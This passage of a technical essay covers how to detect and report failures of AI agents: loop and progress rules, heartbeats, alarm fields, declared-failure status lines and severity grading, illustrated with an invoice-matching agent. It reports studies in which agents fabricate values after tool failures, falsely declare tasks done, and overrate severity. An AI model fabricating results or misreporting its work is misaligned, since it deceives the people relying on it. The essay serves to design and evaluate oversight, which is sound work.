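Suppose the invoice agent does notice that its feed is short and tries to get the other 150 payments. The table shows where each rule first fires if nothing stops the run, assuming the agent's reasoning repeats along with its calls. I have added a progress rule, which fires after five steps without a new payment, and a budget of ten steps.

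| Step | Call | Result | Rules that first fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch up to 400 payments | 250 payments | |
| 2 | Fetch page 2 | Error: unknown option | |
| 3 | Fetch page 2 | Same error | Loop as defined by Chen and colleagues |
| 4 | Fetch page 2 | Same error | OpenHands error rule, OpenClaw warning, Vstorm repeat rule |
| 5 | Fetch up to 400 payments | Same 250 payments | |
| 6 | Count the lines | 250 | Progress rule |
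| 7 | Fetch up to 400 payments | Same 250 payments | |
| 8 | Count the lines | 250 | Vstorm alternation rule |
| 9 | Fetch up to 400 payments | Same 250 payments | |
| 10 | Count the lines | 250 | Older OpenHands alternation rule, budget |

An alarm at step 4 would be the most useful, because it could include the error message. Someone who knows the bank's system might see at once from that message that the system uses a different option for further pages. By step 10, the most recent results all look normal.

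The harness that Fan and colleagues built wouldn't react, since no call occurs five times in a row. An agent that kept alternating would run to step 300. OpenHands' rule for four identical results wouldn't fire either, at least in the older code, which requires the results to be consecutive.

### Waiting that looks like a loop

Now suppose the bank prepares long exports in the background. The agent requests one and checks its status every minute, getting "pending" five times and then "ready". This is called polling, and it is the right thing to do here.

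Vstorm's rule would fire on the third check and OpenHands' on the fourth. OpenClaw would let the agent continue, but from the third check on it would give the agent a note to change its approach, which is bad advice. The harness from Fan and colleagues would give a similar reminder after the fifth check.

If the replies showed rising percentages, OpenHands' current rule would not flag the agent, because the results differ. The older OpenHands code compared the results of shell commands only by the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, so it would have flagged four successful checks even as the export progressed from 10% to 40%.

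OpenClaw avoids false alarms about polling by exempting tools that are marked as repeating by design. But if the bank's export has failed and its status stays at "pending", an agent using an exempt tool can keep checking until it runs out of budget. A deadline on the wait, such as 30 minutes for an export that normally takes five, catches the failed export without flagging normal polling.

### The agent's own report

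An agent can also report that it can't proceed, either in a message or by calling a tool for that purpose. The model makes this judgment from everything it can see, perhaps with a confidence threshold. This can catch problems that a harness counting repeated calls would miss, such as conflicting instructions or two suppliers with the same name.

The argument against relying on self-reports is that they depend on the agent's judgment, which is in doubt when it is stuck. An agent that thinks another attempt is sensible is unlikely to report that the last one was pointless. In 25.2% of runs in tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B repeated a call even though the exact text of that call was still in its history. Prompting it to reflect when it got stuck lowered the share of looping runs only from 57.3% to 55.3%. Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned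 the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker.

Besides poor judgment, loops can come from a harness that has removed information the agent needed. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call from the agent's history, the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

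A self-report can also fail to get through. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that decided to give up because the system wasn't responding to its tool calls. Giving up also required a tool call, so the agent repeated that call with the same explanation each time. A harness that counted identical calls could have ended the run.

The harness can also measure the agent's condition and leave the interpretation to the agent. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a short status block at the start of each cycle, with the time, recent failures, overdue jobs and the state of any helper agents. The agent sees these figures even when it doesn't suspect a problem. Brady reports that the agent diagnosed some of its own faults this way, but the evidence comes from one installation with one operator.

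For the invoice job, I would let the agent report conflicts that only it can detect, and also have the harness count calls without asking the agent whether it is stuck.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

If the agent's program crashes, it sends no report and makes no more calls that could be counted. Any budget check inside the same program stops too. A detector therefore has to treat a missing message as the sign of failure.

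A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer is a countdown that resets whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog raises an alarm or restarts the program. This is the only detector described here that catches a dead process, because it doesn't need the process to do anything.

The invoice harness might send a heartbeat every minute to a monitor on another computer, which raises an alarm after three minutes of silence. A crash at 02:14 would trigger an alarm by about 02:17. The monitor needs its own computer because a power failure would otherwise stop it along with the agent. A second timer could raise an alarm if the report isn't finished by seven, an hour before the finance team arrives. It would also catch a job that never started, like the one in Wu's assistant that nobody had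 scheduled, provided someone had remembered to set the timer.

If a background routine sends the heartbeat, it can keep doing so while the main work hangs on a reply that never comes. If the harness sends the heartbeat only after each completed step, a hang will trigger the alarm, but so will any normal step that takes longer than three minutes. An agent in a loop completes its steps on time and never triggers the alarm, so a watchdog can't replace the other detectors.

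Supervisor programs do a related job within one system. Brady's agent runs as a set of separate processes, and a supervisor restarts any that crash. Over 23 days, this setup handled 714 language model timeouts and several helper-agent crashes without anyone stepping in. Automatic restarts prevent many needless alerts, but someone should still be told about a component that crashes every night.

### Runs that finish smoothly

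Loop detection and the other detectors all miss an agent that accepts bad data and finishes its work. In the original invoice job, the agent repeats nothing and receives no error. The number of matches rises steadily, the heartbeats arrive on time, and the agent reports success well within its budget.

Chen and colleagues' results show that agents can often fail without looping. They trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, using its own loops as examples of what not to do. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success barely moved, from 25.1% to 25.9%. At least 68% of the trained agent's runs therefore failed with no loop for a detector to find. At points where the untrained agent had looped, the trained agent declared the task done 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the untrained agent. The training did help larger models, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from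 37.7% to 44.8%.

The labeling prompt in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* has a similar gap, because any run where the agent wasn't stuck is supposed to get the summary "Agent completed task successfully". The overnight run with 150 missing payments would therefore count as a success. To catch the missing payments, the harness would have to check the result, for instance by comparing the number of payments and invoices.

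## What an alarm should say: type, cause and recommended action

When a harness counts 250 payments against 400 invoices, someone still has to work out what the mismatch means and what to do about it. A message that reads "Invoice job: warning" leaves both to the finance team. Telecom engineers and control-room designers dealt with this problem long ago by agreeing on what an alarm should contain, and most of the fields they chose also suit alarms about an AI agent.

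### Fields in existing standards

The most influential alarm format, known to telecom engineers as X.733, also appears in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open Systems Interconnection — Systems Management* (1992). It sorts alarms into five categories: communications, quality of service, processing error, equipment and environment. Another field gives the probable cause, chosen from a list of more than fifty that includes "corrupt data", "out of memory" and "toxic leak detected". Further fields hold a severity grade and proposed repair actions. 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, kept the repair actions field.

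Vallin and Bjorklund left most of these fields out of their core format to keep it small. They identify an alarm by its type, an optional qualifier and the affected resource, such as a particular network port. A second message with the same three values updates the existing alarm. The format has no field for repair actions, but every system must publish a list of the alarm types it can raise, so operators can prepare instructions for each one.

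*Alarm Service*, part of the Giant Magellan Telescope's software documentation, describes an even shorter record with five fields. The software attaches actions to each alarm separately, and these can include a link to a predefined procedure.

| Content | X.733 | Vallin and Bjorklund | GMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of alarm | One of five categories | Type and optional qualifier | Alarm ID |
| Cause | Probable cause from a list | Possible root causes, optional | Free text, if given |
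| Severity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended action | Field in the message | Instructions prepared for each type | Actions linked to the alarm |

If the recommended action is written for each alarm type, someone can review it well before it is needed. But an action written in advance can't include the details of a particular case, such as which 150 invoices are on hold. An agent's alarm can include both the reviewed action for its type and details from the current run.

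Vallin and Bjorklund also recommend raising one alarm for the underlying problem and listing everything it affects. If a full disk stops a database, the alarm should name the disk, because working on the database won't free up space. In the invoice job, the alarm should name the bank feed and list the 150 affected invoices, since 150 separate alarms would hide the one problem that someone can fix.

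### Alarms that need a response

X.733 allows an alarm for any event, even one that isn't an error. Control rooms use a stricter rule. Vallin and Bjorklund quote ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for the process industries, which defines an alarm as an indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response". They also cite guidance from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, that an operator must knowingly react to an alarm rather than acknowledge and ignore it. Under this rule, a designer who can't name a response to a proposed alarm should make it a log entry instead.

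An automated telescope in the 1990s used a simple system with two kinds of alarm. The MACHO project searched for dark matter by monitoring more than 20 million stars, and its software ran every clear night with little human help. Any program in the system could post either kind of alarm, as Axelrod, Allsman and colleagues explain in *The MACHO Data Pipeline*. A "Show" alarm only informed the operator, for example that the telescope was disconnected when the software started. A "Resolve" alarm meant that a program couldn't continue without an answer, for example because the disk was full and it couldn't create a file.

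The operator answered a Resolve alarm by choosing one of three options:

- "Retry" repeated the failed operation, usually after the operator had fixed the cause, such as by freeing disk space.
- "Continue" moved on without handling the error.
- "Exit" ended the program. This set off another alarm when the controller noticed that the program had died, and the operator could then start a new copy. Operators rarely chose it.

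After more than two years and 30,000 observations, Axelrod and colleagues judged the alarms to have worked well, though they report no figures on the alarms. The options suit almost any failed operation, and the program has a set action for each answer, but the operator has to work out what "Continue" will mean for the missing file.

Many Show messages are not alarms under the control-room rule. An invoice agent could put these messages in its morning report, for example a note that rounding caused two-cent differences on three invoices.

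### A declared failure

A good alarm format doesn't help if the agent answers as though nothing had gone wrong. Sethi and colleagues tested whether giving an agent an explicit way to declare failure makes it more honest. They wrote 1,024 requests in 16 fictional settings, each asking for a specific value, such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood result. The agent had to call a tool that always failed in one of eight ways, and retrying returned the same bad result.

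The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. Sethi and colleagues based their rates on the 688 requests that the tool was designed to answer, because a refusal to answer any of the others could be truthful. With a typical prompt telling the agent to rely on the tool's result, 14.10% of answers were dishonest: the agent presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not providing one. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

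| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout error | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the required field | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The 45.3% is the worst case, not an average. It may also include some harmless answers, because "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication unless the agent adds a warning, and few readers would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a balance.

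Despite the zeros, an explicit error doesn't always keep an agent honest. Kaynar and colleagues saw agents fabricate even after an explicit refusal, though those agents had longer tasks and other ways to reach an answer. Incomplete data was the worst fault in their study but the mildest "ok" result here. This apparent disagreement is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which left a visible gap, whereas half a table can look complete.

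Sethi and colleagues then told the agent to begin every answer with a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 to 6 of the 688. The change improved 92 answers and made one worse. Telling the agent to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to declare, worked less well. It left 4.51% of answers dishonest when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54% when both instructions were used together.

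Sethi and colleagues conclude that agents need a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the status instruction also lists most of the failures in the test, including redacted and unreadable values. That list may account for some of the improvement.

Software kits for building agents don't provide such an alternative by default. Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine kits and found no instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to three of them reduced dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. The CrewAI figures come from the half of the settings that the researchers held out when choosing the instruction.

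A harness can read the status line with a simple text search. More than 99% of answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while answers that omitted the line contained fabrications in 46% to 49% of cases. A missing line is therefore a warning too. But some answers had a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation, so a correct status doesn't make the explanation reliable.

Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, also fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool. Telling them to verify the result reduced fabrication in all three, but the reduction was statistically significant in only two. Sethi and colleagues didn't test the status line on these models. A second Gemini model graded the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30.

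The study also can't show how many false alarms the line would cause. The tool failed every time, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Before relying on the line, a company should test it on tools that work.

In the invoice job, the agent would probably write OK, because the 250 payments it received are real and readable. The harness can fix this by comparing the counts and replacing the bank's "success" with an error such as "incomplete: 250 lines for 400 invoices". Sethi and colleagues suggest making hidden failures explicit in this way but haven't tested it.

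### A short list of types

A status of OK or FAILED is enough to stop a false answer, but a person also needs to know what kind of help the agent needs. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for messages between people and agents that share work. Under this protocol, an agent can decline to decide and give a category such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. The protocol keeps this separate from silence, a timeout or a crash, so that people don't mistake a deliberate refusal for a broken program.

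These categories cover decisions that the agent shouldn't make by itself. An agent also needs types for faulty tools and for runs that have stalled. Seven types and a catch-all would cover most cases:

| Type | When to use it | What a person can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent needs a fact that none of its sources contain | Supply the fact |
| Contradictory instructions | The agent can't follow two instructions at once | Decide which one applies |
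| Tool failure | A tool returns an error or an unusable or incomplete result | Fix the tool or approve another route |
| Unverifiable result | The agent has a result but can't check it | Check it or accept the risk |
| No progress | The agent keeps working without getting closer to the goal | Redirect or end the run |
| Limit reached | The run has used up its steps, time or money | Extend the limit or end the run |
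| Authority exceeded | The next step needs permission that the agent lacks | Approve or refuse the step |
| Other | None of these fits | Read the description |

The harness can report most tool failures, stalled runs and exhausted limits even if the model detects no problem. Recognizing contradictory instructions usually requires the model's judgment.

Several alarm types can fit the same run. If the bank feed is incomplete and the agent keeps requesting it until its budget runs out, then tool failure, no progress and limit reached all apply. The alarm should use tool failure, because that type points to something a person can fix. Reporting only the limit might lead someone to double the budget and pay for more identical requests.

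### Fixed types and free text

Fixed alarm types let people prepare and let programs respond by rule. For example, the harness can send alarms about contradictory instructions to whoever wrote them and alarms about faulty tools to the IT team. It can also group repeated alarms about one fault, which is hard if the model describes the fault differently each time.

A company can also count how many alarms of each type it gets. Shahid and colleagues suggest that frequent refusals to decide may point to missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on the agent's freedom. They haven't yet tested their categories in practice, and the protocol is still a draft.

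The main objection to fixed types is that nobody can list every failure in advance. Vallin and Bjorklund give the example of a device with sockets for detectors. Its manufacturer can't know whether a customer will plug in a smoke detector or something else, so the standard lets customers add a text label to the type. Vallin and Bjorklund warn that these labels can surprise operators, who may have no procedure for them. So they require the system to add each new label to its published list, and ask designers to keep the number of labels small.

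Agents will run into unforeseen failures more often than network equipment does. Without a catch-all alarm type, the model has to assign a new problem to the nearest type, and the wrong team may then get the wrong instructions. Older standards have catch-alls for this reason. The ISO/IEC standard has a general "software error" for cases with no more specific cause, and the 3GPP standard has the cause "Indeterminate", with the event type "Unknown".

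A longer list of types would leave fewer cases for the catch-all but be harder to use consistently. The X.733 list has separate entries for "software error", "software program error" and "software program abnormally terminated", and a model could easily confuse them. A short list with a free-text description is a better compromise for agents.

An agent could use the catch-all type whenever choosing another is difficult, so the harness could require the agent to explain in a sentence why no other type fits. Someone could also read these alarms regularly. If the same problem keeps appearing, it should get its own type and procedure.

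### The full record for the invoice job

Suppose the invoice agent may repeat its standard request to the bank but needs approval to change it. It has repeated the request once and received the same 250 payments. The alarm could look like this:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Tool failure: incomplete result | Harness |
| Resource | Bank feed | Harness |
| Raised | 02:14 | Harness |
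| Severity | Minor, since the work can wait until morning | Rule for this type |
| Question | May the agent fetch the missing payments in smaller pages? | Model |
| Evidence | 400 invoices; 250 payment lines; status "success"; same result on a second request | Harness |
| Probable cause | The bank may limit each reply to 250 lines (unconfirmed) | Model |
| Affected | 150 invoices, listed in an attached file | Harness |
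| Work so far | 250 invoices matched, 150 on hold | Harness |
| Option A, recommended | Fetch smaller pages; should finish within an hour | Model |
| Option B | A person downloads the full statement from the bank's website | Prepared procedure |
| Option C | Keep the 150 invoices on hold and ask the bank about the limit | Prepared procedure |
| What the system can't decide | Whether the company has paid the 150 invoices | Prepared procedure |
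| If nobody replies | The 150 invoices stay on hold | Rule for this type |

The record separates the line counts, which the harness measured, from the page limit, which is the model's guess at a cause that fits them. If someone finds that the bank had an outage at two in the morning, only the probable cause needs to change.

The harness should also attach the bank's original reply, in case the summary leaves out something important, as happened with Wu's "Bad Gateway" message.

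The last two rows guard against paying 150 suppliers twice. The record is enough to answer the question, but a person taking over the whole case would need more.

### How to write a recommended action

EEMUA's criteria for a good alarm, which Vallin and Bjorklund reproduce, include identifying the problem and indicating the action to take. For an agent, the action works best as a one-line question that the recipient can answer without reading further. "How should I handle the feed discrepancy?" leaves the finance team to work out a solution, whereas they can answer "May the agent fetch the missing payments in smaller pages?" with yes or no, and the harness can act on either answer.

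If a yes-or-no question isn't enough, the alarm should list a few options and what each would do. Shahid and colleagues describe a message for this called a whisper, which contains a narrow question, a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. In their example, a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent asks a colleague instead of guessing or sending the whole case for review.

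The default action, which the agent takes if nobody replies, needs as much care as the options. If the agent canceled the older order after ten minutes without a reply, it would still be guessing. Leaving both orders alone is safer, unless one is about to ship. In that case, waiting also has a downside, which the alarm should include.

The options may all be wrong, so the recipient should also be able to reject them and write something else. The alarm should state what the agent hasn't confirmed, especially anything the recipient might assume it has checked. In the invoice job, a person could easily take "missing from the feed" to mean "unpaid", but the agent has no evidence for that.

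A wrong recommendation can be worse than none. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated monitoring task with and without a computer that gave very reliable but imperfect recommendations. Some participants followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. People with the computer also missed events that it did not point out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it.

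This was a laboratory simulation from long before language models, so it can't show how often a finance team would approve a bad suggestion. But the risk may well be greater with agents, because a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong cause. Someone who gets the alarm at eight in the morning may also have less time to check the suggestion than a participant in an experiment.

The alarm should place the evidence close to the recommendation so that the recipient can compare them. Each option should include a way to check whether it worked, such as whether the smaller pages bring the total to 400 payments. If the agent has no good grounds for preferring an option, it should list the options without recommending one. Vallin and Bjorklund similarly treat suggested root causes only as hints.

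Actions that are hard to reverse need more protection. For a tool failure, a prepared procedure might allow the model to suggest another way to fetch data but never a new payment. The harness can enforce this by accepting only approved kinds of action for each alarm type, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

A company can also record what people do with the recommendations. Shahid and colleagues propose storing each change a person makes to an agent's work, along with the reason. If the finance team keeps rejecting smaller pages and downloading the statement by hand, the procedure for that alarm probably needs to change. A high approval rate is harder to interpret, because the advice may be good or people may have stopped reading it. Checking a sample of approved actions against the bank's records would help distinguish the two.

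## Severity levels and who assigns them

The alarm about the short bank feed is graded "minor" because the 150 invoices can stay on hold until morning. Severity depends on how bad the consequences will be if nobody responds and how much time is left to prevent them. A fault that will cost $10,000 in twenty minutes needs a faster response than one that will cost $100,000 next month, which can wait until the office opens.

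### A grid for the invoice job

A company can decide in advance how consequences and time combine. For the invoice job, a small grid is enough:

| If nobody responds | Response can wait for the next working day | Response needed within hours | Response needed within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or extra work | Minor | Minor | Major |
| A loss that people can reverse with effort | Minor | Major | Critical |
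| A loss that nobody can reverse, or harm to people | Major | Critical | Critical |

Suppose the agent raises one of these alarms at 02:14:

- The feed is short, and 150 invoices are on hold. Waiting only delays the job, so the alarm is minor.
- The feed is short, and the agent has already passed the 150 invoices to the payment software as unpaid. The software will pay them at six. Most suppliers would return the money, but collecting it could take weeks, so the alarm is major.
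- The feed shows a pending payment of $60,000 to an unfamiliar account, and it matches no invoice. The bank can cancel it until three. After that the money may be gone for good, so the alarm is critical.

The same fault causes the first two alarms, and one is more severe only because of the payment queue. The second alarm also becomes critical at five o'clock, when an hour remains.

The $60,000 payment may be harmless, since tax payments don't have supplier invoices either. That doubt affects the agent's confidence that something is wrong, but it shouldn't lower the severity. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance of fraud, the expected loss is 0.05 × $60,000 = $3,000. A billing error that has certainly cost the company $3,000 has the same expected loss, but it can be corrected during office hours, whereas the suspicious payment needs a prompt call to the bank. An alarm that showed only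 the $3,000 would hide this difference, so it should read "critical if real, unconfirmed" instead.

Models may be better at judging whether an alarm is real than how severe it is. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognizing false security alerts and still caught most real attacks. Models have done much worse at rating severity, although those results come from other tasks and mostly from older models.

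### Three established scales

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US rule for large airplanes, grades alerts by how soon the crew must know and respond. A warning requires the crew to know and respond immediately. A caution requires them to know immediately and respond later. An advisory requires them to know and may require them to respond later. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

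The US military's scale for hazards leaves time out. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, has four categories:

| Category | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million |
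| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

The scale also has thresholds for environmental damage. Paying 150 invoices of $600 twice would be negligible on this scale, so a finance team would need lower thresholds. The standard allows tailored definitions if the responsible authority approves them.

MIL-STD-882E grades an accident's probability, from "frequent" to "improbable", separately from its severity, and then combines the two grades in a matrix. A catastrophic but improbable accident and a negligible but frequent one are both rated as medium risks. The matrix helps engineers decide which hazards to reduce before anyone uses the system, but it is less useful once a fault has happened and someone has to deal with it.

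Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants usually give alarms a high, medium or low priority so that the operator knows which to respond to first. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. These targets are used together with limits on how many alarms each operator receives.

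The split applies to alarms that sound. exida, a consultancy that trains control-room engineers, points out in *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* that this can differ a lot from the split among all the alarms a plant has configured, because some alarms almost never occur. An invoice system could reasonably have ten kinds of critical alarm if most of them stay silent all year.

### When most alarms are at the top

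A priority is useful only if it lets people put something else off. Suppose an operations team receives 100 alarms, of which five are urgent. If only those five are marked high, the team finds them all by opening five alarms. If 60 are marked high, including the urgent five, and the team opens them in random order, it will open about 51 on average before reaching the last urgent one (5 × 61/6). With no priorities, it would open about 84. Marking 60 alarms high still helps a little, but the last urgent one may wait for hours.

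Severity inflation is common in industry. In a thesis on industrial alarm systems, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit, which would be 25% to 30% of alarms if the limit were 5%.

One likely reason is that the person who sets the priority faces no consequences for setting it too high. An engineer who marks a dangerous condition as low priority may have to explain that decision after an accident, but if they mark a trivial condition as high, an operator loses a few minutes and nobody investigates. Once many trivial alarms are marked high, anyone with a more serious one has to mark it high too.

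Aircraft designers try to keep the most severe alert levels meaningful. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on its rule for cockpit alerts, warns that crews can become desensitized to the meaning of the colors. The rule therefore limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts.

According to exida, some engineers enforce the 5% limit directly by scoring every configured alarm on its possible consequences, ranking the scores and giving high priority to the top 5%. This stops priority inflation, but if more than 5% of a plant's alarms signal dangerous conditions, some of those will be marked medium. It seems better to treat the split between priority levels as a reason to investigate. *Alarm management by numbers*, by the control-system supplier Emerson, suggests acting when more than 15% of alarms are high priority or fewer than half are low.

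The investigation may find that the priorities are right. The IChemE Safety Centre says that too many top-priority alarms mean either wrong priorities or a grossly unsafe plant. If the invoice agent really comes close to paying the same invoice twice every week, someone should make the payment software reject invoices that the company has already paid. MIL-STD-882E ranks warning devices fourth among five ways to deal with a hazard, behind removing it, changing the design and adding protective features.

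These percentages are meaningful only with a fair number of alarms. An agent that raises three alarms a month will often have one at the top severity level, which is already a third of the total, so a company would have to pool several agents or look at a whole year.

### Grades set by a fixed rule

With a fixed rule, people decide the grade before the alarm occurs. The same facts then always get the same grade, and an agent can't change it by arguing. The rule can still account for circumstances. The FAA advises that some alerts may need a higher level in certain phases of flight, and asks designers to state which information the level depends on. The invoice rule could similarly check the payment queue before grading a short feed.

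Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested fixed grades on an agent system for financial audits. They adapted the four military categories and tied each one to a response:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Halt and escalate immediately |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on the results |
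| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | People check samples from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Almost no effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

Each monitor had a grade assigned in advance. The researchers generated a set of documents for each of 120 fictional companies, then made a second copy with one planted error for 100 of them, which gave 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The rules sent 10,210 of these, all L3, to automated tracking and the other 243, all L2, to people. No finding was graded L1 or L4.

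This reduced the number of findings for people to read by a factor of 43, but it doesn't show that they received the right ones. The monitors behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained a planted error. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from one monitor that reported missing documents in every run because the test's simulator counted hidden Mac files as documents. The other 23 flagged runs where the system had extracted unusually little information compared with other runs.

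The rules may also have graded the most important problem too low. The audit system read every document as an invoice, including bank statements and shipping papers, which set off one L3 monitor about 46 times per run. It also compared documents without access to the related ones, and it never reported an error, planted or not. An audit system that can't find errors seems to fit the definition of L2. Boston and colleagues recognized the defect from the pattern of findings, but the rules graded each finding separately and sent all 10,057 from this monitor to tracking, where nobody was due to review them.

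A further rule could catch this. If the same minor alarm appears in every run, the harness would raise a new alarm about the common cause and grade it separately. Rules can't anticipate every problem, though, and an alarm of the type "other" has no obvious grade until a person or a program reads it.

### Grades set by the agent

An agent can grade a case that nobody foresaw, because it can read the details. The best evidence on how well models do this comes from computer security, where people grade software flaws from 0 to 10. The grader answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score and a level.

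Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to assign severity levels to 240 reports of flaws from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding them. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. No model chose the right level for more than 49.58% of reports with any of the prompts tested. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Further training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but that figure is biased upward because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

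The models' errors were mostly overestimates of severity, and every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. If agents grade alarms the same way, they will rate almost none as low severity.

Feng and colleagues found two patterns in the models' reasoning that would also matter for alarms. The first was treating a possible consequence as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and said it could lead to further attacks. The flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high. An invoice agent could similarly write that a short feed "could lead to 150 duplicate payments" and grade it critical even though no payments are queued.

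The second habit was to assume the worst when information was missing. This was partly caution, but reports also rarely contain the evidence needed to justify a low grade, which must rule out every plausible route to disaster. A single such route is enough to justify a high grade.

Newer models may still do this. In a test with four reports, Claude Opus 5.5 read one about a site that let users change their e-mail address without a password. It reasoned that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganized the report to separate what the tester had observed from what the tester feared, the score fell to 4.2.

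It is hard to say which score was right, because Huntr had published 8.1 and the US government's vulnerability database had published 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that official sources disagree, and attributes much of this to missing information and different interpretations of "worst case". So some of the models' errors may be defensible, but that wouldn't explain why they hardly ever choose "low".

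None of these models graded its own alarms. An agent might well grade its own work more leniently. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, for example, argued that its actions should have succeeded but didn't check whether they had.

### Grades set by a second model

A second model assigning severity would not be judging its own earlier decisions. But it would rely on the agent's message, and confident wording easily swayed Advani's judges, so the second model would also need the original evidence.

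The closest measurement to agent incidents is in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Its author graded defects in a multi-agent system, and a panel of four models regraded 18 of them. The panel agreed with the author on the severity of 13 and the category of 15. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for severity. With so few defects, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81, so the true agreement could be anywhere from near chance to excellent.

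Larger studies in medicine suggest that ratings depend heavily on the choice of model. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and had them rate depression in 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, whereas stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. Correcting for models that generally score too high or too low removed much of this effect, but the raters still disagreed about individuals. If a company switches models, its number of critical alarms could therefore jump even though the agents' work hasn't changed.

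Asking the same model again doesn't reveal the problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had four models judge how safely chatbots responded to people at risk of suicide. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, each model scored between 0.92 and 0.98 for agreement with itself over five runs, but the four models scored only 0.78 for agreement with each other. When GPT-4o disagreed with clinicians, it most often rated a response they considered best practice as having a high potential for harm.

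A second model might still help catch severe cases that a rule misses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports a small trial in which two model judges graded the errors in 100 answers and flagged every answer that a human expert considered severe. They also flagged about five times as many answers as the expert did. The published rates imply that, at the middle threshold, the expert found only two severe answers and the judges flagged eleven, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence.

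Results in emergency medicine are also mixed. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites studies in which agreement between models and people ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models graded 89.11% of cases correctly. They recognized emergencies well but more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. Half of the test cases were emergencies, which makes the task easier for a model that tends to grade high, but very few of an invoice agent's alarms would be emergencies.

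One experiment compared a second model with fixed rules, though for approving actions rather than assigning severity. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated 20 faults in a chemical plant and let agents try to keep it running. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 cases when nothing checked the agent's actions, in 15 when a second model checked them, and in 7 when fixed rules did. With the three larger models, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 cases when the agent's actions were checked.

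### Facts from the agent, grades from the rule

The evidence favors setting severity levels by rule and using models to supply the facts the rule needs. Feng and colleagues recommend something similar for security flaws, partly because models make mistakes even in the final calculation. Two of the models scored a set of answers at 9.8 when the formula gives 10.0.

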